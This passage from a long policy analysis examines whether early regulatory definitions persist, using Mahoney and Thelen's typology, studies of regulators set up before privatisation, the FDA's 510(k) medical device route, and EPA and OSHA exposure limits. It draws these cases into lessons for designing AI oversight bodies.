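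Conversion means putting an existing rule to a new use. In 1964 Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to deal with workplace discrimination, but a political compromise left the law very weak. The commission's officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges interpreted the law broadly. Mahoney and Thelen, drawing on work by Robert Lieberman, describe the result as one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

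They expect the kind of change to depend on whether defenders of the old rule can block reform and how much room officials have to interpret that rule.

| | Little room for interpretation | Much room for interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can block reform | Layering | Drift |
| Defenders cannot block reform | Displacement | Conversion |

This makes it harder to argue that an early definition lasts for decades simply because it came first. A definition can keep the same wording for thirty years while its effect changes completely. Mahoney and Thelen add that important parts of the research on path dependence suggest that lock-in is rare. They also argue that the people who benefit from an arrangement have to keep finding political support to sustain it. The urn model leaves this work out, because each draw automatically reinforces the last.

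The employment commission also fits poorly with the symptom view, because if weak coalitions produce weak agencies, it should have stayed weak. It became stronger because it had outside allies, an ambiguous law and sympathetic courts, and a new agency can't count on all three.

People who worry about early definitions can fairly reply that drift often favours those who gained from the original rule. As people moved to Japan's cities, the governing Liberal Democratic Party deliberately didn't shift parliamentary seats to match, which helped it stay in power. It only had to block an update, rather than win an argument for a new rule. The same would be true of a company that falls outside a legal definition of dangerous AI if the technology moved further from that definition each year.

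The reply doesn't always hold, because the direction of drift matters. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation, more of those models escape the law and the developers gain from delay. If they instead use more computation each year, the law covers more of their models, and they have a reason to ask for a revision. In Mahoney and Thelen's example of drift working against the original winners, kings who could block the abolition of monarchy still lost influence as parliaments grew.

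### Statistical tests of order

The best numerical evidence on order comes from economists who studied what happened when governments sold their telephone and electricity companies. Some governments set up a regulator before the sale, some afterwards and some not at all.

Wallsten (2003), in *Of Carts and Horses*, found that countries with a telecommunications regulator in place before privatisation had more investment and more telephone connections than other countries. Investors also paid more for the companies. An earlier version of the study, *Does sequencing matter?* (Wallsten, 2002), suggests that investors want extra compensation for risk when the rules are unclear. The higher price is evidence that investors cared about the order, but it doesn't show that customers benefited, since investors would also pay more for a company if they expected its regulator to allow high charges.

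Zhang, Parker and Kirkpatrick (2004), in *Competition, Regulation and Privatisation of Electricity Generation in Developing Countries*, ran a similar test on 25 developing countries from 1985 to 2001. They used the fixed effects method, which compares each country with its own past. Suppose one country generates 1,000 units of electricity per person and another generates 500. The first sets up a regulator and privatises, and its generation rises to 1,100. The second privatises without a regulator, and its generation rises to 520. The method compares the 10% rise with the 4% rise, so the first country's higher starting level doesn't affect the result. Zhang and colleagues also adjusted for changes that affected every country in the same year, such as a worldwide recession.

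Their results for having a regulator first were:

- Electricity generated per person was about 6% higher, which was significant at the 5% level. If order made no difference, chance alone would produce a result this strong less than one time in twenty.
- Generating capacity per person was about 4.5% higher, also significant at the 5% level.
- Capacity utilisation, meaning how much electricity a country got from the plants it had, was not significantly higher at first. It became significant when Zhang and colleagues allowed a delay of one year.
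- Labour productivity gave no clear answer, partly because some of the employment figures mixed electricity workers with water workers.

Neither having a regulator nor privatising made a significant difference by itself, which suggests that the combination mattered.

The effect of putting the regulator first was modest compared with that of income. In the same calculation, an 11% rise in income per person would be expected to increase electricity generation by about as much.

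### Why better-run countries might choose the better order

Fixed effects control only for differences between countries that stay constant over time, such as one country having always had honest courts. If voters elect a capable government that sets up a regulator, repairs the public finances and then privatises, the method can't separate the effects of these changes on output.

Performance could also determine the order, which would be reverse causation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that governments may hurry to get rid of their worst electricity companies and take longer over the better ones, which leaves time to set up a regulator first. Researchers might then credit the regulator with success that the better companies would have had anyway. Zhang and colleagues admit that their method doesn't necessarily remove this problem.

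The study's dates give more reasons for caution. Eight countries set up a regulator in an earlier year than they privatised, and seven of those are in Latin America. Privatisation there mostly came as part of wider reforms that split up the electricity industry, whereas in Asia it more often meant inviting private companies to build new plants. Only India, Kazakhstan and Pakistan set up a regulator after privatising, and the study lists no regulator for ten countries. It therefore has few direct comparisons between the two orders.

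Countries that set up a regulator before privatisation also tended to introduce competition before privatisation. Zhang and colleagues tested the two sequences in separate calculations, so some of the benefit they found for early regulators may be due to early competition.

Cambini, Ezzat and Staropoli (2017), in *Do reforms sequences matter for telecom sector performance?*, tried to deal with reverse causation in another way, using instrumental variables to study 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa from 1995 to 2010. An instrument influences whether a country reforms but affects the outcome only through reform, so researchers can use it to isolate the part of the reform that the outcome didn't cause. Their instruments were each country's level of democracy, legal tradition, income from natural resources and date of independence. They decided against fixed effects, which would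 have discarded any characteristic that never changed within a country, such as its legal tradition.

They found that having a regulator before privatisation led to more fixed telephone lines but also to higher prices. Having a regulator before competition led to fewer fixed lines, lower productivity and higher fixed-line prices, but had no effect on access to mobile phones or their prices. *Do reform sequences affect the telecommunications sector?*, a later summary of the published article by Cambini, Ezzat and Staropoli, nevertheless describes an early regulator as essential, especially for mobile phones.

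The instruments are open to doubt. Oil income, for example, may influence whether a government reforms, but it can also pay for telephone networks directly. Cambini and colleagues adjusted for average income, which removes only part of this problem. The result depends heavily on the adjustments, because the raw averages are in the opposite direction, with 11.3 fixed lines per 100 people where a regulator had preceded privatisation and 13.1 elsewhere. Only Bahrain, Qatar, Sudan and the United Arab Emirates privatised first, and three of those are rich Gulf states.

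Cambini and colleagues explain the bad results partly by regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. They point out that a regulator without enough money or technical expertise may depend on those companies for information. This explanation is plausible, but their data can't confirm it because they didn't measure regulators' budgets or staff.

All these studies test whether a regulator should come before a private market, not whether it should get powers before expertise. Zhang and colleagues recorded only whether a country claimed to have an electricity regulator outside the direct control of a ministry, so a regulator with many engineers and no powers would count the same as one with strong powers and no engineers. The studies show that order can plausibly matter through investors' expectations, but they can't settle the dispute over how to build an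 AI oversight body. Companies were also selling advanced AI before most such bodies existed, so governments can no longer set up the regulator before the market.

### How to tell a cause from a symptom

The cleanest test remains a comparison of two agencies whose order differed by accident. Suppose a legislature creates two agencies in the same law, with the same powers and promised budget. One hires its engineers on time, but the other waits three years because a court case over its office building holds up recruitment. If order matters, the second agency should work worse even after its engineers arrive. If order only reflects political and financial support, the two should end up working about equally well, because they had equal support.

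A hiring freeze counts as an accident only if it covers the whole government, because one that ministers applied just to agencies they disliked would be a sign of weak support.

Where no such pair exists, researchers can check whether the difference in results came before the difference in order. If electricity output in the regulator-first countries was already growing faster several years before privatisation, the order can't have caused it. Researchers can also look at outcomes that the order of electricity reforms shouldn't affect, such as how well a country collects taxes. If tax collection improved just as much in the regulator-first countries, better government in general would be the more likely explanation.

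Changes in political support provide another test. When a friendly government replaces a hostile one, an agency's budget and backing may improve within a year while its statute and early definitions stay the same. If the agency's work then improved quickly, that would suggest that lack of support had been the main problem. If the agency got the money and the engineers but still couldn't correct a definition that its own staff thought wrong, that would suggest that the early choice of definition explained more of the problem.

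## Do early definitions last? Medical devices at the FDA

The history of medical devices at the FDA comes close to that last test. In 1976 Congress gave the agency wide powers over devices and a rule that let companies sell a new device if it was "substantially equivalent" to an old one. The agency's device bureau then had only a "relative handful" of staff, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI, 2017). By 2017 its successor had about 1,700, but the rule was still the main way for new devices to reach the American market.

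### What the FDA knew before it had powers

Until 1976 the FDA could act against fraudulent devices but couldn't review a device before it went on sale. President Kennedy proposed such a review in 1962, but after the thalidomide disaster Congress passed only his proposals on drugs. In 1969 President Nixon asked for a device law, and the health department set up a committee under the heart specialist Theodore Cooper. By the FDA's account, the Cooper Committee attributed 10,000 injuries to devices, more than 700 of them fatal. In 1970 the committee called for an inventory of all existing devices and proposed sorting them into three classes.

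FDA officials started work on devices before Congress acted, according to Peter Hutt, the agency's chief counsel at the time, in the Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010). He and two colleagues drew up the inventory, for which about 1,000 companies reported 8,000 devices. They also appointed panels to classify devices and created a device bureau. All of this was "technically unauthorized". They wanted the House of Representatives to notice, and it did. Hutt then spent two months rewriting the bill with a House lawyer, a congressional aide and a representative of the drug manufacturers.

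Few people at the FDA worked on devices, however. O'Reilly (2019), a junior member of the industry's negotiating team in these years, recalls in *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?* that one professional at the FDA handled every question about devices in 1970. By 1973 the agency had a device and radiation centre with 95 employees, but much of the centre's work was on X-ray machines. The negotiators expected Congress to fund the new system after passing the law, but Congress did not fund it.

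The FDA got its legal powers over medical devices after it had gained much of the relevant knowledge but before it had the money. It knew roughly what was on the market and had panels to judge how risky each type was, but it lacked enough people to review devices one at a time. Its history therefore doesn't fit the simple account in which an agency gets powers before anyone understands the technology.

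But the experts had little to do with the crucial phrase, "substantial equivalence". O'Reilly can't remember why the negotiators chose it, and suspects they took it from patent law. Patent lawyers soon objected that a company claiming equivalence might be admitting that its invention wasn't original. The bill's sponsor had to write to the FDA to explain that the phrase meant something different in the 1976 law, which didn't define it.

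### Three classes and a duty to report

The law sorts devices by risk:

- Class I covers simple products such as tongue depressors, for which general rules on manufacturing and record-keeping are enough.
- Class II covers products such as powered bone drills, which may also need performance standards or other special controls.
- Class III covers products such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves, which sustain life or could cause serious harm, and for which nobody knows enough to rely on the lighter controls.

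A class III device normally needs premarket approval. The maker must give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical data, and the FDA inspects the factory.

Devices already on sale on 28 May 1976 were harder to deal with. Hutt told the Institute of Medicine that the drafters had earlier failures in mind. In 1958 Congress had given makers of food additives three years to win approval, then had to pass two more laws to extend the deadline. The drafters therefore let old class III devices stay on sale until the FDA called for evidence on each type, and they set no deadline for the FDA to do so. The lack of a deadline caused serious problems, but the drafters had thought about it and knew the agency well.

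Congress also didn't want makers of old devices to have the market to themselves while newcomers waited for approval. It let a substantially equivalent device enter on the same terms as the old one if the maker notified the FDA 90 days beforehand under section 510(k) of the amended statute. According to Hutt, the drafters wrote that section as a reporting duty, so the agency would know what was on sale. They gave the FDA no authority to approve anything under 510(k), and until 1990 a company could go ahead if the agency hadn't objected in time.

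The FDA then turned a notification requirement into a review, and Congress ratified the change in 1990. A requirement to register AI models could become more demanding in the same way.

Companies immediately saw the advantage of having a device count as old. A product qualified if it had crossed a state line before the law took effect, so O'Reilly's employer, Procter & Gamble, shipped a few cases of hospital gowns and drapes from Memphis to a warehouse 38 minutes away in Mississippi.

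### How small steps add up

To clear a device through 510(k), an FDA reviewer compares it with an existing one, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no new kinds of safety question. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device. *Medical Devices* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, noted that a company in 2008 could cite the 20th version of a device sold before 1976.

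Suppose that 1% of the original implants fail within five years, and that each new version fails a tenth more often than the one before. A laboratory test is unlikely to reveal a rise from 1% to 1.1%. After 20 new versions the failure rate is 1% × 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7%, even though every comparison with the previous version looked reasonable.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) uses FDA records to trace the chain of earlier devices behind DePuy's ASR XL hip, which the FDA cleared in July 2008 without a clinical study. The chain went back more than five decades and included 95 devices, 52 of them different versions of the part that forms the hip socket.

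The last link in the chain combined several predicates. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) explains that the implant's surface, its metal-on-metal joint and its large head each resembled something the FDA had already cleared, but no earlier device had combined all three. The chain went back to three hips from before 1976, all of which had gone out of use long before 2008 because patients needed repeat operations far more often than with other hips.

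In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of ASR XL hips needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year.

This was a notorious failure, so it can't show how often such chains go wrong. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* covers a whole product group. Eleven of its meshes each had more than 100 descendants. Two of them predated the law, and the FDA's database had no summary for another six. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests but gave no results, and none contained clinical data. FDA reviewers may have seen more than the public can, but outsiders can't check the evidence these chains started from.

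### A temporary arrangement that lasted 43 years

Congress expected the FDA to work through the old class III types fairly quickly. By 1983, according to a House report cited in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), nearly 1,000 of about 1,100 new class III devices had entered the market as equivalents of old ones.

Lora Lohr depended on a pacemaker that failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor blamed the wire carrying the signal to her heart. The FDA had cleared that model of wire through 510(k) in 1982, while telling the maker not to treat clearance as an endorsement of its safety. The Supreme Court allowed her to sue the maker. It also noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing a device for full approval and 20 hours reviewing a 510(k) notification.

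Both figures come from testimony in 1987. Jeffrey Shapiro (2015) objects in *Federal Courts Erroneously Continue to Claim that FDA Only Spends 20 Hours* that judges have repeated the lower one in at least 52 later opinions although it is badly out of date. His law firm had recently helped prepare a 510(k) submission of about 8,000 pages. When he asked the FDA for a newer average, it had no record of one. The 60-to-one ratio is therefore good evidence about reviews in the 1980s but not today.

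In 1990 Congress ordered the FDA to decide by December 1995 whether each remaining type belonged in class III, and then to schedule full approval for those that did. The agency published a plan in 1994 without completion dates. GAO's auditors later found from the FDA's databases that in fiscal years 2003 to 2007 the agency had cleared 228 of 342 class III submissions through 510(k), covering 24 types of device. Two-thirds of the 228 were for devices flagged in the FDA's own records as implantable, life-sustaining or of significant risk. Four of the 24 types were among those that the FDA had said in 1994 posed an unreasonably high risk to public health.

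The number of unresolved types fell slowly, as FDA's *515 Program Initiative* and GAO's follow-up record show.

| Date | High-risk types from before 1976 awaiting a decision |
|---|---|
| Late 1970s | More than 170 |
| 1994 | 117 in the FDA's plan |
| 2009 | 26 |
| December 2019 | None |

The FDA settled roughly six device types a year between 1994 and 2009, but fewer than three a year after that, and it missed a mid-2015 target. The pace slowed even though companies had been paying fees towards the cost of reviews since 2002, which gave the agency more money for reviewers.

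The FDA had meanwhile asked the Institute of Medicine, a body that advised the government on health, to examine the 510(k) route for class II devices. The institute's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) found that the FDA had judged only 1–4% of notifications not equivalent in each year from 1976 to 2009. Its committee concluded that 510(k) could not become a test of safety and effectiveness while the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device. The committee advised the FDA to gather the information needed to design a replacement, which Congress should then enact. It also wrote that the FDA cleared 99.5% of devices with new technology, but this figure looks wrong because the GAO estimates it drew on imply about 88%.

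Device companies lobbied hard against the institute's recommendations. In 2012, O'Reilly recounts, Congress ordered the FDA to withdraw guidance based on them.

### The case for 510(k)

One argument for the 510(k) route is its low cost. GAO reported that in 2005 an average 510(k) review cost the FDA about $18,200, while a full approval cost about $870,000. The agency was deciding about 2,300 class II submissions a year. Putting them all through full approval would have cost about $2 billion, compared with about $43 million through 510(k).

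The route also makes gradual improvement easier. Read literally, the 1976 law barred a company from using 510(k) if it claimed its device was safer than the old one. The FDA read the law more loosely, and in 1990 Congress endorsed that reading and let companies cite newer devices as predicates. But as the Institute of Medicine points out, companies don't have to match the best device available, because they can cite any lawfully marketed predicate.

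Serious recalls are rare. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, which covers 2008 to 2017, a 510(k) device had a 0.9% chance of the most serious kind of recall within nine years of clearance, compared with 5.8% for a device with full approval. For recalls of any kind, the figures were 12.6% and 32.0%. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that companies had recalled 6.2% of plastic surgery devices cleared between 2008 and 2023, with 0.3% in the most serious category.

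These figures don't show that comparison works better than full approval, because full approval is meant for the riskiest devices, which would probably fail more often under any system. Critics of 510(k) cite a finding from *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* that 80 of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009, or 71%, involved 510(k) devices. That share doesn't show that comparison works worse, because by GAO's count about 31 times as many devices on the FDA's lists had entered through 510(k) as through full approval. The Institute of Medicine saw no public-health crisis, but it also thought the available data too poor to judge confidently whether 510(k) devices were safe.

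Recalled predicates might provide a better test. A company may cite a device as a predicate even if the manufacturer withdrew it for safety reasons, unless the FDA or a court ordered the withdrawal. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* lists this practice among researchers' main concerns. If devices with recalled predicates are recalled more often, a fault may have carried over from the predicate, or that type of product may be dangerous. A convincing study would compare devices of the same type, cleared at about the same time, with and without a recalled predicate.

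Another repair is the De Novo route, for new devices that don't need full approval but have no predicate. According to O'Reilly, FDA reviewers invented it by labelling some 510(k) submissions "de novo" and judging them on their merits. This was illogical, since 510(k) requires equivalence to a predicate and these devices had none, but Congress later accepted it. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, the De Novo route is layering. It helps with the first device of a kind, but later ones can cite that device as a predicate and go through 510(k).

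### AI devices in the same system

The FDA now applies this system to medical AI. In 2024 it cleared 155 AI-enabled devices through 510(k), according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Their submissions cited 141 different main predicates, 50 of which didn't use AI. All but four of the predicates had also been cleared through 510(k).

*The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* looks at products for intensive care. Of 27 American devices, 24 went through 510(k) and three through De Novo. Most differed only slightly from their predicates, such as in the patients they covered or the data they used. But three had predicates designed for different conditions, parts of the body and kinds of image. Since a predicate must have the same intended use, the FDA seems to interpret "intended use" very broadly.

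The FDA (2026) began to consider a different approach in August, when it issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the paper's basic idea of assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the approach as "competency-based". Testing competence would be a real departure from comparing a device with a predicate, but the discussion paper is not binding. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the FDA has also made AI a priority for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year. Only Congress can replace the standard of equivalence, though guidance can change what evidence reviewers ask for.

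Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to write separate rules for AI models that academic hospitals develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. RAPS's *Tarver* reports that the FDA's device centre is rehiring after job cuts in 2025. An agency can evidently lose capacity quickly while its statutory definitions stay in place.

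### Why the definition lasted

A lack of expertise is the weakest explanation. Experts had studied devices for years before the law passed, and the FDA's chief counsel helped write it. By 1994 the agency had identified the old device types that worried it most, but it was still clearing some of them through 510(k) more than a decade later.

Workload explains the early years much better. Full approval reviews of the roughly 1,000 class III devices that the FDA had admitted as equivalents by 1983 would have taken 1.2 million hours, at 1,200 hours each. That would have occupied about 95 people full-time for seven years, as many people as the whole device and radiation centre employed in 1973. The Institute of Medicine also found that understaffing had made the agency more willing to rule devices equivalent, because any other decision created more work. But workload doesn't explain why the pace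 slowed after 2009.

From 1990, the statute's wording matters more. The law required the FDA to clear a device with an eligible predicate even if reviewers disliked the predicate. Each clearance also set a binding precedent and added another possible predicate. This process resembles the urn and has the increasing returns that Pierson's narrow sense of path dependence requires.

Industry's reliance on 510(k) helps explain why Congress kept the wording. Companies had built their products and budgets around it, and in 2012 they defended it successfully. They had also lobbied for an easy route in 1975, before they had anything invested in it, so the early choice can't explain all of their influence.

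Most likely, then, a staff shortage turned a stopgap into the normal route, and the statute and the companies relying on that route kept it in place. For the old class III devices this was lock-in, because Congress, GAO and the FDA all agreed on the remedy and the agency still took until 2019 to finish. The case for lock-in is weaker for class II devices, because the institute wanted to replace 510(k) for them but admitted that nobody yet had enough information to design the replacement.

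The 170 or so old class III types could help show how much each cause contributed. If workload was the main obstacle, the FDA should have settled types sooner when they needed fewer hours of review, and faster in years when it had more staff. If industry reliance mattered more, the types sold by the most companies should have taken longest, even after allowing for the work involved. Delays caused by the statute should have shortened after 2012, when Congress let the FDA settle each type by administrative order instead of a full regulation. Joint registries and similar records could also show whether failure rates fell once a type moved from 510(k) to full approval, compared with types that hadn't yet moved.

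## When early rules are revised and when they stay: air, chemicals and workplace exposure

The FDA's history alone can't show whether staffing, the wording of a statute or industry pressure does most to preserve an early rule, because all three had the same effect. The EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) make a better comparison. In the spring of 1971 they issued their first limits on harmful substances in the air within a month of each other, the EPA for outdoor air and OSHA for workplaces. Both were new and short of time, and both relied on earlier scientific work by others. The EPA has since rewritten its limits several times, while OSHA still enforces most of the ones it adopted in 1971.

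### The EPA's first 120 days

President Nixon signed the plan for the EPA in July 1970, and its first administrator, William Ruckelshaus, took office on 4 December. *The Guardian* (Williams, 1993), the agency's published history, puts its initial workforce at more than 5,000. Most came from existing programmes in the departments of the Interior, Agriculture, and Health, Education and Welfare. The Agriculture Department's pesticide programme had often tried to thwart the health department's.

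The Clean Air Act, as codified in the U.S. Code section *National primary and secondary ambient air quality standards*, gave the EPA 30 days from 31 December 1970 to propose national standards and at most 90 more days to make them final. The EPA published the final standards on 30 April 1971, the 120th day.

The deadlines covered only pollutants for which the government had already issued "criteria", its summary of the evidence on their effects. Some of the science therefore came first, so this is a less clear case of powers before expertise than it looks. But the science was thin. In the EPA (1971) press release, Ruckelshaus said the research was at "the outer limits of our capability" and that the agency's own scientists disagreed about carbon monoxide.

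The inherited staff also brought their old departments' opinions with them. In January 1971 a court ordered Ruckelshaus to begin the process of suspending the pesticide DDT, and to consider suspending it at once. After a sixty-day review, he declined to suspend it immediately. His advisers were former Agriculture Department staff who, according to Williams, stressed the benefits of pesticides and played down debatable health risks. Ruckelshaus banned DDT in June 1972, after public hearings and reports from two study groups. An agency can therefore start with many experts and still get advice it later rejects, because those experts were trained in a department with a different purpose.

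The EPA's early choice to have separate offices for air, water and other kinds of pollution lasted much longer than its position on DDT. Ruckelshaus planned to abolish these offices in the last of three phases of reorganisation and group staff by function, such as research or enforcement. The agency never carried out that phase, partly because Congress had written a separate statute for each kind of pollution and partly because reorganising would have distracted staff from enforcement.

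### How the air standards changed

The 1971 standards covered sulphur oxides, particles, carbon monoxide, photochemical oxidants, nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons. The EPA has since dropped hydrocarbons and added lead.

In 1979 the agency replaced its standard for photochemical oxidants, a broad group of chemicals in smog, with one for ozone alone. It also raised the permitted level from 0.08 to 0.12 parts per million, according to Legal Planet's *Evolving Air Quality Standards* (2023). The two figures aren't strictly comparable because they measure different things, but this first revision apparently loosened the standard. The agency later tightened the limit, reaching 0.07 in 2015.

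The particle standard changed most. The EPA's *Timeline of Particulate Matter (PM) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)* gives these annual limits for protecting health:

| Year of decision | Particles covered | Annual limit (micrograms per cubic metre) |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | All suspended particles | 75 |
| 1987 | Up to 10 micrometres across (PM10) | 50 |
| 1997 | Up to 2.5 micrometres across (PM2.5) | 15 |
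| 2013 | PM2.5 | 12 |
| 2024 | PM2.5 | 9 |

The change in what the standard measures matters more than the reduction in the limit. Suppose one city's air contains 70 micrograms of particles per cubic metre, 20 of them fine, and another's contains 80, 8 of them fine. The first city meets the 1971 limit and the second, which may just be dusty, exceeds it. Under the 1997 limit for fine particles, the second city passes and the first fails. The EPA adopted the 1997 limit because researchers had linked fine particles to hospital admissions and early deaths, and simply lowering the 1971 limit would have kept dust in the measurement.

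The 1970 law let the EPA revise its standards from the start, in the same way as it had issued them. In 1977 Congress also required the agency to complete a "thorough review" of the evidence and the standards by the end of 1980 and every five years afterwards. In *Kentucky v. EPA* (2026), judges on the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, called this requirement an "action-forcing device" to stop the standards falling too far behind the science.

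The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, an independent group of experts, reviews the same material about a year before the agency's deadline and recommends changes. The administrator can reject its advice but must explain why. Opponents of a decision can use this public record in court, so the agency cannot quietly keep an old limit.

The reviews have often run late. Nine deadlines had passed by the end of 2020, but the EPA's timeline lists only five completed decisions on particles after 1977, in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2013 and 2020. The first came more than six years after its deadline, which left the 1971 definition in force for 16 years. Later decisions came about six to ten years apart. The revision clause therefore limited how long a poor definition could last, but it could still last much longer than five years.

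The standards were also easier to keep than the measures needed to meet them. In Los Angeles, the EPA proposed a parking surcharge that would have reached $450 a year for each of more than 90,000 downtown spaces by 1976. Businesses, unions and drivers objected, and the agency backed down. When Congress created the review duty in 1977, it also extended the deadlines for meeting the standards (Congressional Research Service, 2020).

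### Workplace limits from 1968

OSHA's founding law let the agency, for two years, turn existing federal standards and national consensus standards into binding rules without the usual rulemaking. In 1971 it adopted about 400 exposure limits that the Labor Department had already applied to government contractors. Those limits came from a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private scientific association. OSHA took about 25 more from a standards body.

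Congress didn't intend these limits to last. A Senate report called it "essential that such standards be constantly improved and replaced". But most have not changed since they were adopted, according to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014). They are mostly based on the immediate effects of exposure and don't reflect newer research on the long-term effects of lower doses. OSHA had limits for only about 470 substances in 2014, although thousands of chemicals were in commercial use.

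The first obstacle was a 1980 Supreme Court ruling on benzene, which causes leukaemia. OSHA had cut the limit from 10 parts per million to 1, the lowest level it thought feasible, because it knew of no safe exposure. The court rejected the new limit because OSHA hadn't shown that workers faced a significant risk at the old one. The justices gave a one-in-a-thousand chance of death as an example of a significant risk, but didn't set a threshold. OSHA has since generally estimated the risk over a 45-year working life before tightening a limit. It must also show that companies can meet the new limit and that the cost won't threaten their industry's existence.

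In 1989 OSHA tried to deal with 428 substances at once. It lowered the exposure limits for 212, set first limits for 164, left 51 unchanged and raised one. Its staff discussed more than 2,000 studies and surveyed 5,700 companies. The agency expected the new limits to prevent an average of 683 deaths a year.

Both companies and unions challenged the rule. Some companies argued that OSHA had covered too many substances in one proceeding, while the unions thought several limits were too weak. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule, although the challenges concerned only 23 of the 428 limits. The judges wanted OSHA to explain the risk from each substance and show that each affected industry could comply. If they had struck down only the challenged limits, more than 350 of the 376 new or stricter ones would have survived.

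The government didn't appeal to the Supreme Court, and in March 1993 OSHA went back to enforcing the 1971 limits. In *Air Contaminants* (1993), the notice withdrawing the new limits, OSHA wrote that many of the old ones were out of date and didn't protect workers well enough.

OSHA tried again in 1995 with a much shorter list. It identified 60 priority substances, narrowed them to 20 and then studied seven in detail for several years, but didn't propose a limit for any of them. This was partly because exposure to some of the substances had fallen sharply and companies had introduced controls voluntarily. For others, the analysis would have taken more staff and money than the agency wanted to commit.

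OSHA says it has issued full standards with new exposure limits for only 16 agents since 1970, or about one every three years. At that pace, replacing the limits for another 400 would take more than 1,000 years. The agency now publishes stricter limits from California, a federal research institute and ACGIH alongside its own, and recommends that employers consider using them.

This is a stronger case of lock-in than the FDA's device predicates. OSHA calls many of its own limits inadequate, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, supported an update in 2011. Replacement limits exist, and some are already law elsewhere. The 1992 ruling didn't directly affect the 25 states and territories that run their own workplace safety programmes, and some kept enforcing the 1989 limits. California now has the most extensive list among them. The experience of these states and territories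 makes it hard to argue that only the old federal limits are workable, although a state that keeps stricter rules may also have stronger unions or industries that can comply more cheaply.

### Old chemicals and old power plants

The EPA has also left some early rules in place for decades. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies keep using tens of thousands of existing chemicals unless the agency showed that one posed an "unreasonable risk". Even then, the EPA had to choose the least burdensome restriction that would give adequate protection. It had no timetable for reviewing existing chemicals. It could order a company to test one only after finding grounds for concern, and it often lacked the evidence to do so.

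Asbestos was the main test of this law. After about ten years of work, the EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989. In 1991, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban. The court found that the agency had not adequately compared the costs and benefits of a ban with those of milder measures, such as warning labels or limits on particular uses, though it didn't dispute that asbestos was dangerous. After that ruling, the EPA had little reason to try to ban chemicals it knew less about, and it completed no other ban of an existing chemical under the same power before Congress changed the law.

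Congress amended the law in 2016. It removed the requirement to choose the least burdensome restriction, told the EPA to judge whether a risk was unreasonable without considering cost, and set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals. The agency still considers cost when it chooses a restriction. In 2024 the EPA used the amended law to ban chrysotile, the only type of asbestos American companies still imported. The agency and the substance were the same as in 1989, which suggests the change in the law mattered a great deal. But asbestos use had also fallen sharply by then, so fewer companies had a reason to fight the ban.

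Old power plants had a legacy exemption, meaning lighter treatment for plants that existed before a law took effect. The 1970 clean air law required the best available pollution controls at major new sources. In April 1971, Ruckelshaus promised limits on nitrogen oxides from "new and modified" power plants but described the prospects for controlling existing sources in time as bleak.

Such an exemption is meant to spare owners a sudden expense, but it can keep the dirtiest plants running longer. Suppose an old plant costs $40 million a year to run, and a cleaner replacement would cost $44 million, including $8 million for pollution controls. The owner saves $4 million a year by keeping the old plant. If the old plant needed the same controls, it would cost $48 million a year and the owner would replace it.

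An old plant can lose its lighter treatment if its owner modifies it, so owners and regulators have long argued over which repairs count as modifications, and they still do. The National Association of Manufacturers' *House Committee Advances Most Comprehensive CAA Revisions in 35 Years* supports a bill to clarify which changes at existing plants require a new permit.

A rule can also fail because it is so drastic that officials seldom use it, as happened with hazardous air pollutants such as vinyl chloride. The 1970 law told the EPA to list these pollutants and set limits with an "ample margin of safety". For a cancer-causing chemical with no known safe dose, that could have meant banning all emissions and so closing factories. The agency listed only a handful of pollutants in twenty years. In 1990 Congress wrote a list of well over a hundred into the statute and told the EPA to base its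 first limits on what the cleanest plants in each industry had already achieved. This milder approach let the agency cover far more pollutants.

### Which explanation fits best

The agencies' legal duties differed in ways that match the results fairly well.

| Rule | Duty to review | What the agency must show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor air standards | Every five years, since 1977 | The limit is needed to protect health, whatever it costs | Repeated revisions, often late |
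| Workplace limits | No fixed timetable | Significant risk, and that each industry can comply | New limits for 16 agents since 1970 |
| Existing chemicals, 1976–2016 | No fixed timetable | Unreasonable risk, and no less burdensome remedy | Court overturned most of the asbestos ban |
| Existing chemicals since 2016 | Reviews with deadlines | Unreasonable risk, judged without cost | Chrysotile ban in 2024 |

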